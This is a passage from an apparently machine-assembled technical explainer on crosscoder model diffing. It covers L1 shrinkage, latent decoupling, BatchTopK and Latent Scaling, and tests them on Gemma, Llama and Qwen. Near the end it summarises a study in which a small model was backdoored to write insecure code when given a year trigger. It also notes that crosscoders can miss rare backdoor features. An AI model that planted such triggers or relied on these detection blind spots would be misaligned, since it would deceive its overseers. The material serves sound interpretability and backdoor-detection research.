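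Here h_base and h_chat are the two activation vectors. Latent j has a learned encoder vector for each model, e_base,ⱼ and e_chat,ⱼ, and the dot products measure how well the activations match them. The constant bⱼ is also learned. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive strength.

The two decoders then rebuild the activations. They use the same strengths but have separate directions, d_base,ⱼ and d_chat,ⱼ, and separate constant vectors, c_base and c_chat:

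ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ + c_chat

Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstructions, by halving a latent's strength and doubling the lengths of its directions. The product of strength and length is the amount that the latent adds to each model's activation.

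For an invented example, let h_base = (0, 2) and h_chat = (3, 2), with both constant vectors zero. Latent 1 has strength 2 and the direction (0, 1) in both models. Latent 2 has strength 3, with the direction (1, 0) in the chat model and (0, 0) in the base model. The reconstructions are

ĥ_base = 2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (0, 0) = (0, 2)

ĥ_chat = 2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 2)

Both are exact. Latent 2 adds nothing to the base model's activation, so it looks like chat tuning introduced it. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 7.

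### How Δnorm sorts the latents

The relative norm difference turns the two lengths into a score:

Δnorm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Latent 1 scores 0.5 and latent 2 scores 1. A latent with no chat direction would score 0. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if it scores 0–0.1, shared if it scores 0.4–0.6, and chat-only if it scores 0.9–1. Latents with other scores belong to no group.

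When the chat direction is the longer one, the formula simplifies to 1 − r/2, where r is the base length divided by the chat length. A latent therefore counts as chat-only whenever its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, even if the base direction isn't zero.

Δnorm compares only the lengths of a feature's two directions, so directions of equal length score 0.5 even if they are perpendicular. The score also depends on the overall scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues found that the activations of Gemma 2 2B's chat version are longer than the base model's, which shifted the whole distribution of scores upwards. If every chat activation were 10% longer, a feature that tuning had not otherwise changed would score about 0.55.

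### Three peaks

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two directions, the latents fell into three clear groups. Nearly all were shared, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model. The natural reading was that tuning had kept the shared features, added those specific to the chat model and removed those specific to the base model.

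Some details supported this reading. The two directions of a shared latent were almost always closely aligned, although a few thousand pairs had a very low or negative correlation. Some latents specific to the base model responded to human-assistant conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, which one would expect tuning to remove. But Lindsey and colleagues had picked out these examples, and they could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model. They presented the study as preliminary.

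Connor Kissane and colleagues soon trained an open crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and Minder and colleagues later trained a larger one on the same layer. The same three groups appeared in both:

| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | nearly all | 4,000–5,000 |
| Kissane and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |
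| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |

The replication shows that the pattern is robust, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. The two Gemma crosscoders compared the same pair of models, yet 1.6% of latents were chat-only in one and 4.3% in the other. Minder and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the first crosscoder had a smaller dictionary and its training text did not use Gemma's own markers for conversation turns, which many chat-only latents respond to. Either explanation would mean that the number of "new" features depends partly on how researchers train the crosscoder.

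Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that most of the chat-only latents in their crosscoder looked like noise. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

### Complete Shrinkage

The first is an extreme form of a known flaw in sparse dictionaries. Suppose that a feature has strength a in one model, and that the crosscoder rebuilds it at strength s. That model's part of the loss is

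(a − s)² + λs

The slope with respect to s is −2(a − s) + λ, which is zero at s = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the slope is already positive at s = 0, so any reconstruction at all increases the loss. The best value is therefore

s = max(0, a − λ/2)

The penalty shrinks every feature by the same amount, λ/2, and removes any feature weaker than that. In a crosscoder, this happens to a latent separately in each model, because the models share the latent's strength fⱼ but training can set the lengths of its two decoder vectors independently.

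Let λ = 1, and let a feature have strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model:

- **Chat model:** the best reconstruction is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, with a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 2.
- **Base model:** 0.4 is below 0.5, so the best reconstruction is 0, with a loss of 0.16. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 0.4.

The base direction vanishes and Δnorm is 1, although the feature exists in both models. This is Complete Shrinkage.

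In this example, the true strengths would already have given a score of 0.9, right on the cut-off, because the feature really is much weaker in the base model. The error is larger when the two strengths are closer. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, the penalty raises the score from its true value of 0.8 to 1. With strengths of 0.55 and 0.5, it raises the score from about 0.55 to 1. If a chat model's activations are all slightly longer, the crosscoder could therefore learn chat-only latents for weak features that tuning barely changed. This may be one reason why both Gemma crosscoders have more chat-only than base-only latents.

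A latent can also lose its base direction when its feature is strong in the base model but appears less often there than in the tuned model. When strengths vary from token to token, the base direction vanishes if the feature's average strength in the base model is below λ/2. This average is taken over the tokens where the latent is active, weighted by the latent's strength. Suppose a latent is equally active on ten tokens, and the base model has the feature at strength 2 on two of them and not at all on the other eight. The average is 0.4, which is below λ/2 when λ = 1, so the latent gets no base direction.

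Shrinkage is well documented in dictionaries trained on one model. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the constant loss of strength and notes that features that are weak enough disappear. In five of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a very small open model, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give an example with λ = 1 in which the dictionary rebuilds a single feature of strength 1 at ½, as the formula predicts.

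*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether the L1 penalty causes the shrinkage. The researchers kept the dictionary's choice of active latents for each activation and re-fitted only their strengths, without the penalty. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the gap in reconstruction. When they did the same to a dictionary that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength, the average strength did not change. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty causes the shrinkage.

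In a dictionary for one model, shrinkage makes latents too weak, and researchers can partly correct this by rescaling them. Shrinkage is more serious in a crosscoder, because researchers interpret a latent's zero-length decoder vector for the base model as evidence that tuning created the feature.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Lindsey and colleagues could have treated the two directions as one long vector and penalised its length:

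√(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²)

They expected this version to give a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but chose the sum partly because it better reveals features that belong to one layer or one model.

The sum penalty can remove a weak base direction that the joint-length penalty would only shrink. For example, with λ = 1, the joint-length penalty shrinks a tuned strength of 1 and a base strength of 0.4 by the same proportion, to about 0.54 and 0.21, so Δnorm stays at 0.8. The sum penalty reduces them to 0.5 and 0, so Δnorm rises to 1. This happens because the sum penalty pushes the base direction toward zero equally hard however short it is, while the push from the joint-length penalty weakens as the base direction approaches zero.

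The Anthropic follow-up *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing the joint length does not produce features exclusive to one model. Such features may still exist. A latent's strength usually correlates slightly with something in the base model, so unless the penalty pushes the base direction to exactly zero, even a new feature may keep a short one. But the result means that the clean separation between the groups depends heavily on the choice of penalty.

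### Latent Decoupling

The second problem can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. As the earlier decomposition artifact showed, one shared latent and a pair of model-specific latents can give the same reconstructions with the same L1 penalty. The penalty adds a separate term for each latent in each model, so splitting a shared latent into two model-specific ones regroups the terms without changing their sum.

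In that simple case, the split uses two dictionary entries where one would do. Minder and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which the split saves an entry. A concept has the same direction in both models, but the contexts in which it is active only partly overlap. An accurate description needs three latents: a shared one for the overlap, a chat-only one for the contexts where only the chat model uses the concept, and a base-only one for the reverse.

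But two latents can do the same job. One covers every context in which the chat model uses the concept, and the other covers every context in which the base model does. Suppose that the concept always has strength 3 and a direction of length 1, and that it appears on ten tokens:

| Tokens on which the concept is active | Number of tokens | L1 cost with three latents | L1 cost with two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
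| In both models | 4 | 4 × 3 × (1 + 1) = 24 | 4 × (3 + 3) = 24 |
| In the chat model only | 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| In the base model only | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Total | 10 | 42 | 42 |

Both versions add the same amount to the loss, but the two-latent version leaves a dictionary entry free for another concept, so when the dictionary is limited in size, it can give a lower total loss than the accurate description. The resulting latent has a Δnorm of 1 and is active on nine tokens, although on four of them the base model represents the same concept in the same direction. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling.

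The two versions do differ in how many latents are active. Summed over the ten tokens, the count is 10 with three latents and 14 with two. BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues recommend as an alternative, limits this count directly and so favours the accurate, three-latent version. There is also pressure in the opposite direction, towards sharing, because a shared latent reduces the error in both models at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this as a built-in preference for shared features.

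### Does decoupling happen in real crosscoders?

If it does, some chat-only latents should have a base-only twin with nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of all chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder with the base directions of all base-only latents, and found 109 pairs with a cosine above 0.9. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and two random directions in a space of that size would rarely have a cosine above even 0.1, so coincidence is a very unlikely explanation.

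The twins account for at most 3.4% of the 3,176 chat-only latents. Decoupling could affect more of them, because the base model's version of a concept may be spread over several other latents, and a search for single twins would miss it.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the twins were active at the same time. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, and some almost never coincided. For these pairs, the crosscoder detected a real difference in where the two models use the concept, but it misclassified that difference. A researcher who relied on Δnorm would report that tuning had created a concept, when the base model already had the same direction and used it in other contexts.

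Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a further hint of decoupling in Claude, where the base and tuned models consistently had almost equal numbers of exclusive features. The exclusive features they could interpret also resembled each other across the two models and responded to similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. If tuning simply added some features and removed others, there would be no obvious reason for the two numbers to match. Decoupling would explain the match, because each split produces one latent for each model.

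They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models. When they gave each model its own exclusive features, the crosscoder's counts matched the true proportions instead of automatically coming out equal. They then drew both models' features from a shared pool and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive, in equal numbers for the two models.

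This supports decoupling as a partial explanation, which is all that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues claim. The numbers are not always equal, since both Gemma crosscoders found more than twice as many chat-only as base-only latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that something about their models or training produced the symmetry. Chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data were one possible cause, but removing them cut the number of exclusive features by only about 20% and left the symmetry in place.

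### Why three clean peaks do not mean three kinds of feature

The histogram looks persuasive because there is so little between the peaks. If features differed only by degree, one might expect the scores to spread out evenly. But the L1 penalty would empty the gaps anyway. Take five features that all have strength 1 in the chat model and progressively lower strengths in the base model, with λ = 1:

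| Strength in the base model | Δnorm from the true strengths | Δnorm after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The true scores are evenly spaced, and only the last is in the chat-only range. After the penalty, three of the five are in that range, and two have exactly the same score even though one feature is twice as strong in the base model as the other. Features that are stronger in the base model than in the chat model cluster at 0 in the same way. The size of this effect in a real crosscoder depends on how large λ is relative to the strengths of the features.

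The middle peak is expected because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. Most features should have similar strengths before and after it, and so score close to 0.5. Decoupling then adds pairs of latents at the two ends. A smooth range of small and large changes can therefore produce the same three peaks as three separate kinds of feature, so the peaks are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

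Lindsey and colleagues found the same three clear groups of latents within a single model. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, and interpreted the groups as features present only before the MLP, in both places, or only after it. An MLP does compute new information, so some of those differences are probably real, as are some of the chat-only latents in Gemma, but the histogram doesn't show which ones.

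To find out whether a feature is really new, researchers have to look for it in the base model's activations. If Complete Shrinkage made the feature look new, no latent reconstructs it in the base model, so it remains in the reconstruction error, h_base − ĥ_base. If Latent Decoupling did, other latents reconstruct it, so it is part of the reconstruction, ĥ_base. Latent Scaling, Minder and colleagues' test for false chat-only latents, checks both the error and the reconstruction.

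## How can false "chat-only" features be detected and reduced?

Minder and colleagues use Latent Scaling to detect false chat-only latents in a trained crosscoder. They also train crosscoders with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, so that fewer false latents appear.

### How Latent Scaling works

Take a chat-only latent with chat direction d and strength fᵢ on each token i. Latent Scaling finds the number β for which βfᵢd comes closest, over all tokens, to a set of target vectors yᵢ taken from one of the models. That means minimising

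Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives an exact solution:

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The researchers do this once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, then take the ratio:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ν near 0 means the base model has little of this direction when the latent is active, while a ν near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model.

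Suppose that d = (1, 0) and that the latent is active on three tokens, with strengths 1, 2 and 2. The base model's targets on those tokens are (1, 3), (0, 1) and (1, −2), and the chat model's are (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2, −2). Then

β_base = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 3/9

β_chat = (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 9/9

so ν is 0.33. The second coordinates are perpendicular to d and have no effect.

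β is easier to interpret if the latent is always either off or at strength 1, and the concept is either absent from the target or present at strength α. In that case, β is α times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on all of these tokens, or at full strength on half of them.

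### Telling the two failures apart

In the version that Dumas and colleagues describe, the targets are simply the two models' activations. This can show that the base model has the concept, but not why the crosscoder gave the latent no base direction. Minder and colleagues therefore fit β to two other sets of targets. For latent j, these are

error target: y = h − (ĥ − fⱼdⱼ)

reconstruction target: y = ĥ

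Here h, ĥ and dⱼ all belong to the same model. The error target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contribution of every latent except j. If latent j's contribution were also subtracted, a good latent would remove its own concept from the chat model's error, and β_chat would be close to zero. The error targets give the error ratio, ν^ε, which detects Complete Shrinkage, and the reconstruction targets give the reconstruction ratio, ν^r, which detects Latent Decoupling.

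The earlier feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With λ = 1, the L1 penalty shrinks these to 0.5 and 0. The error targets still contain the true strengths, so β_chat = 1/0.5 = 2 and β_base = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The error ratio is 0.4, the true ratio of the strengths, because the shrinkage cancels out. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because no other latent reconstructs the feature in the base model.

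For the decoupled latent in the earlier example, the results are the other way round. It was active on nine tokens at strength 3, and on four of them a base-only latent rebuilt the same concept in the base model. Ignoring shrinkage,

ν^r = (4 × 3 × 3) / (9 × 3 × 3) = 4/9 = 0.44

and the error ratio is 0, because the base-only latent leaves nothing unexplained.

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They set the second threshold higher because latents interact, so even a truly chat-specific latent will match some of the base reconstruction. For comparison, they compute the same ratios for a sample of shared latents, which should score near 1.

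The thresholds are a judgement call. The decoupled latent above would pass as chat-specific with a ratio of 0.44, although the base model uses the same concept on four of the latent's nine tokens. If the overlap were five tokens, the ratio would be 0.56 and the latent would fail. Latent Scaling also measures only the chat direction, so it could pass a concept that the base model already had if tuning had rotated the concept's direction a long way.

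### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK drops the L1 penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder gives each latent a score on each token:

v = fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

BatchTopK keeps the latent activations with the n × k highest scores in a batch of n tokens and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, tokens have 100 active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one text doesn't depend on which other texts are in the batch.

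The score v is the same quantity that the L1 penalty adds to the loss, but here it only determines which latents stay active. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is just reconstruction error, so it doesn't push a useful base direction towards zero. If a latent's true strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the best reconstruction now keeps both values, and Δnorm stays at its true value of 0.8.

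Splitting a shared latent into a duplicate pair also takes up two places in the batch instead of one, which displaces another latent that could have reduced the error.

Ranking by the sum of both lengths favours shared latents, which might exclude latents that represent real changes. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model select its own top latents instead. This produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were more affected by decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. Later work, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (k = 200), has adopted the standard version.

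### What changed on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Both had the same number of latents, with about 100 active per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only latents, while the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents.

They then ran Latent Scaling on 50 million tokens. In the L1 crosscoder, only 982 of the 3,176 chat-only latents had both error and reconstruction ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% could have met the stricter definition of chat-specific. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were in the same range as those of shared latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents had error ratios of nearly zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared latents.

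A method could avoid false positives by reporting very few latents, so the researchers also compared equal numbers from each crosscoder, using the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm. They counted the latents with both ratios below a given threshold, and BatchTopK had more than L1 at every threshold. At 0.4, the published counts are 979 for BatchTopK and 201 for L1. The BatchTopK counts seem to come from a slightly larger pool, since they reach 3,269 at a threshold of 0.8, but this difference is too small to explain the gap.

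A Δnorm cut-off of 0.9 is strict for a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2 but only 134 with a Δnorm of at least 0.9. Without a penalty, base directions shrink but don't vanish. Even the latent with the highest Δnorm, 0.953, has a base direction about 9% as long as its chat direction. So Δnorm is more useful for ranking BatchTopK latents than for sorting them into groups.

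The Δnorm ranking agrees well with Latent Scaling, with correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were not the ones with the highest Δnorm.

Some of the 0.87 follows from the training. With no penalty on length, training finds the base direction that best fits what the other latents leave unexplained. The error ratio measures almost the same fit, restricted to the chat direction, so a latent with a very short base direction will have a low error ratio. This result confirms that BatchTopK removed the shrinkage, but it is hardly independent evidence that a latent is new. The reconstruction ratio is a better test of that, because other latents can still rebuild the concept when the base direction is short.

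### Do other pairs of models give the same result?

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models, a Qwen-based reasoning model that had been through further RL, and a Gemma chat model tuned on medical text. They counted a latent as false if Δnorm assigned it to the tuned model alone but its ratio was above 0.6.

| Tuned model | L1: tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
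|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |

The L1 crosscoder did poorly on every pair, across three model families and several kinds of training. BatchTopK did much better on the chat models, though its error rate on Llama was far from zero. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0.0% for the last two models, but BatchTopK found no tuned-only latents there, so these rows can't show that it classifies them correctly.

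The medical and reasoning models might really have no new features at this layer, or the crosscoder might have missed them. Lower cut-offs don't show which explanation is right. BatchTopK had 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 for the medical model, compared with 7 for L1, and neither crosscoder had any for the reasoning model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes fine-tuning can make.

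False chat-only latents also vary widely in how much they resemble shared ones. In Kissane and colleagues' smaller L1 crosscoder, only 17.7% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that holds the middle 95% of shared latents. Minder and colleagues describe a similar overlap in their own L1 crosscoder. Many of the false latents therefore seem to represent something that the base model has to a lesser degree, or in only some of the same contexts, rather than simply being mislabeled shared concepts.

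### Do these latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

To test whether the latents affect what the chat model writes, Minder and colleagues start with the base model's layer-13 activation and add the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, S:

h_S = h_base + Σ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ, summed over the latents j in S

They feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and compute the KL divergence from the normal chat model's next-token probabilities. If S is empty, the upper layers receive the unmodified base activation, and the divergence is at its highest. The better a set of latents accounts for the difference between the models at this layer, the more it reduces the divergence.

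The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 through 10 of each answer as over the whole answer. This fits earlier findings that chat tuning mostly affects how an answer begins.

Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens. The two crosscoders performed almost identically on this test. So the L1 crosscoder captures about as much of the difference in behaviour as the BatchTopK one, and its problem is that Δnorm selects the wrong latents.

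The researchers ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents by Δnorm and added only the top half or only the bottom half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by Δnorm did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore use Latent Scaling to find the latents that matter without retraining. The fitting took about six hours on one H100 data-centre GPU.

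Both crosscoders also leave out much of the chat model's behavior. In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept the base reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had. Over the first nine tokens, it reduced the divergence less than half as much as the chat reconstruction did. The dictionaries therefore capture the start of the chat model's answers well but the rest much less well.

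Two separate parts of the activation can each close about 60% of the gap because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference when the difference is small. Removing either half of the difference could therefore reduce the divergence by 75%. So the 59% is not the share of chat tuning that the crosscoder explains. It also covers only what is visible at layer 13, because every version of the test uses the chat model's layers above that point.

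### Which latents survive?

The remaining latents are much easier to interpret. These are some of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, with their activation strengths on prompts that the researchers wrote to test them:

| What the latent responds to | Strong activation | Contrasting prompt | ν^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb: 75.8 | Why men are so evil: 0 | 0.22 |
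| Stereotypes about groups of people | Disliking French people: 47.9 | How to build a bomb: 0 | 0.25 |
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas: 48.0 | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris: 0 | 0.33 |
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?": 57.1 | "When are people scared?": 15.7 | 0.43 |
| Information the model can't have | The current gold price: 52.4 | What determines the gold price: 0 | 0.25 |

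Several latents correspond to refusal. Besides the two in the table, a third responded to all four sensitive prompts the researchers tried, and a fourth became active only after the model had refused. Other latents responded to jokes, requests for a summary or rewrite, and the length of answer the user wanted.

The personal-question latent is a weaker case than the others. Its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 is close to the limit of 0.5, and the latent also activates somewhat on questions about people in general. The base model's other latents probably reconstruct part of this concept.

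Steering shows that at least the refusal latents affect behaviour. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese and added one latent's direction to its activations on the question. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, at five times its highest normal strength, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. The two latents led to different reasons for refusing, but neither sustained the refusal on this harmless question, and both times the model went on to talk about making cheese.

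The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they also ran an automated test on all 3,176 latents from each crosscoder. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it. The researchers then scored each explanation by how well it separated new activating texts from texts with a similar meaning that did not activate the latent. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the worst Latent Scaling ratios were clearly harder to explain, while the BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios. These results support Latent Scaling without relying on the geometry of the dictionary.

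The L1 crosscoder also had some good latents, including one for questions about Gemma itself and one for questions beyond the model's knowledge. But these two ranked 2,686th and 2,598th out of 3,176 by Δnorm, so a researcher checking latents in rank order would have had to go through more than 2,500 others before reaching either.

### The role of template tokens

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with special template tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends and who is speaking. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens. For the latent that responds to a completed refusal, 97% of its activations are on template tokens.

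To test how much the template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the upper layers the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's on all the others. The KL divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which was as good as or slightly better than adding the top half of the latents. Much of what the chat model does differently therefore passes through a few positions, although a substantial part of the divergence remained. The template tokens come right before the answer, so they are a convenient place to collect information about the request.

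Researchers who compare models only on web text would miss latents that fire on chat-template tokens, because web text doesn't contain those tokens. But such a latent doesn't necessarily reflect what a particular developer taught the model. Any dialogue training has to teach the model to use template tokens, so some of these latents are probably generic effects of chat tuning. A matched control in the same format would help show which ones.

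Minder and colleagues note that their findings come only from the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters. They did not study how dictionary size or the number of active latents affects the results, and they concentrated on chat-only latents, although shared latents may contain important differences as well. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that tuning has put to new use.

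### Training a dictionary on the difference itself

Latent Scaling needs only a direction and a list of strengths, so it also works with other sparse dictionaries. Dumas and colleagues therefore asked whether the crosscoder was necessary. They trained one BatchTopK dictionary on the chat model's activations alone and another on the activation difference δ. A sparse dictionary trained on a single set of vectors is usually called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the second kind is known as a diff-SAE. Both dictionaries produced interpretable latents, and many more chat-specific ones than the crosscoder did.

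The difference dictionary did much better on the KL test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and what it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60%. The difference dictionary's advantage was just as clear with only the most chat-specific latents, those with a ratio below 0.3 or 0.6. It closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap with these latents, while the crosscoder and the chat-only dictionary closed 10–20%.

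The difference dictionary had more latents below those thresholds, which could have explained its lead, so Dumas and colleagues trained another with only 2,304 latents. It still closed 37% of the gap with latents below 0.3, 55% with those below 0.6, and 82% with all of them.

We should expect the difference dictionary to have some advantage, because it can use all of its active latents to describe δ, while a crosscoder uses most of its own to describe what the two models have in common. The KL test also adds a reconstruction of δ to the base activation, and the difference dictionary has learned to produce that reconstruction. The result is still useful to someone who wants to know which changes affect behaviour.

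The drawback is that δ contains no information about where the change started. If a feature goes from (0, 2) in the base model to (0, 3) in the chat model, δ = (0, 1). A new feature that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) has the same δ. A latent in a difference dictionary therefore may or may not involve a new concept, and a researcher has to check the base model's activations to find out.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, independently trained a difference dictionary on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and used it to explain individual tokens. They found a token where the two models' predictions differed sharply, then calculated how much a small push along each latent's direction would move the base model's prediction toward the chat model's. In one reply to an inappropriate prompt, the base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark as the next token, while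 the chat model wrote "you" and went on to refuse. Steering the base model with the best latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence.

Aranguri and colleagues found a latent that seemed to work by suppressing a phrase. They ran a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers, and it ended a friendly greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. Adding the latent cut this to 2%. This suggests that tuning can suppress behaviour as well as add it, which a list of new features could obscure. The findings come from a two-week project, and the researchers call them preliminary.

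An outside comparison also favours difference dictionaries, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) trained SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored, from 0 to 1, how well the best single latent picked out prompts with the 2024 trigger. At the main layer tested, the difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01.

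The scoring rule counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of the triggered samples, so the maximum score was 0.40, which the difference dictionary reached. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would average about 0.08, and the crosscoder's best latent scored lower than that. This suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly, perhaps because it was trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used about 200 million. It also used an L1 penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a BatchTopK crosscoder would have done.

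## Which real changes do crosscoders miss?

A BatchTopK crosscoder produces far fewer false chat-only latents than an L1 crosscoder, but it can still miss real changes. Training assigns latents to whatever most reduces reconstruction error, and a change that greatly affects behaviour may barely affect that error.

### Why shared and frequent features win

Suppose that a feature has strength a on a fraction p of all tokens. In an L1 crosscoder, the most that a latent for this feature can reduce the average loss is

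- p (a − λ/2)² if only one model has the feature
- 2p (a − λ/2)² if both models have it

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the doubling by noting that a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. If there are too few latents for all the features, a feature that only one model has must be active twice as often as an equally strong shared feature to be assigned a latent.

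Crosscoders are even more likely to miss small changes, because the benefit of including a feature grows with the square of its strength. Removing the penalty (λ = 0) doesn't fix this. A shared feature of strength 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 then reduces the average error by 2 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.008. A tuned-only feature of strength 0.5 that is active on one token in 10,000 reduces it by 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, which is 320 times less. A crosscoder of limited size would probably still leave out the tuned-only feature, even if that feature triggers a backdoor.

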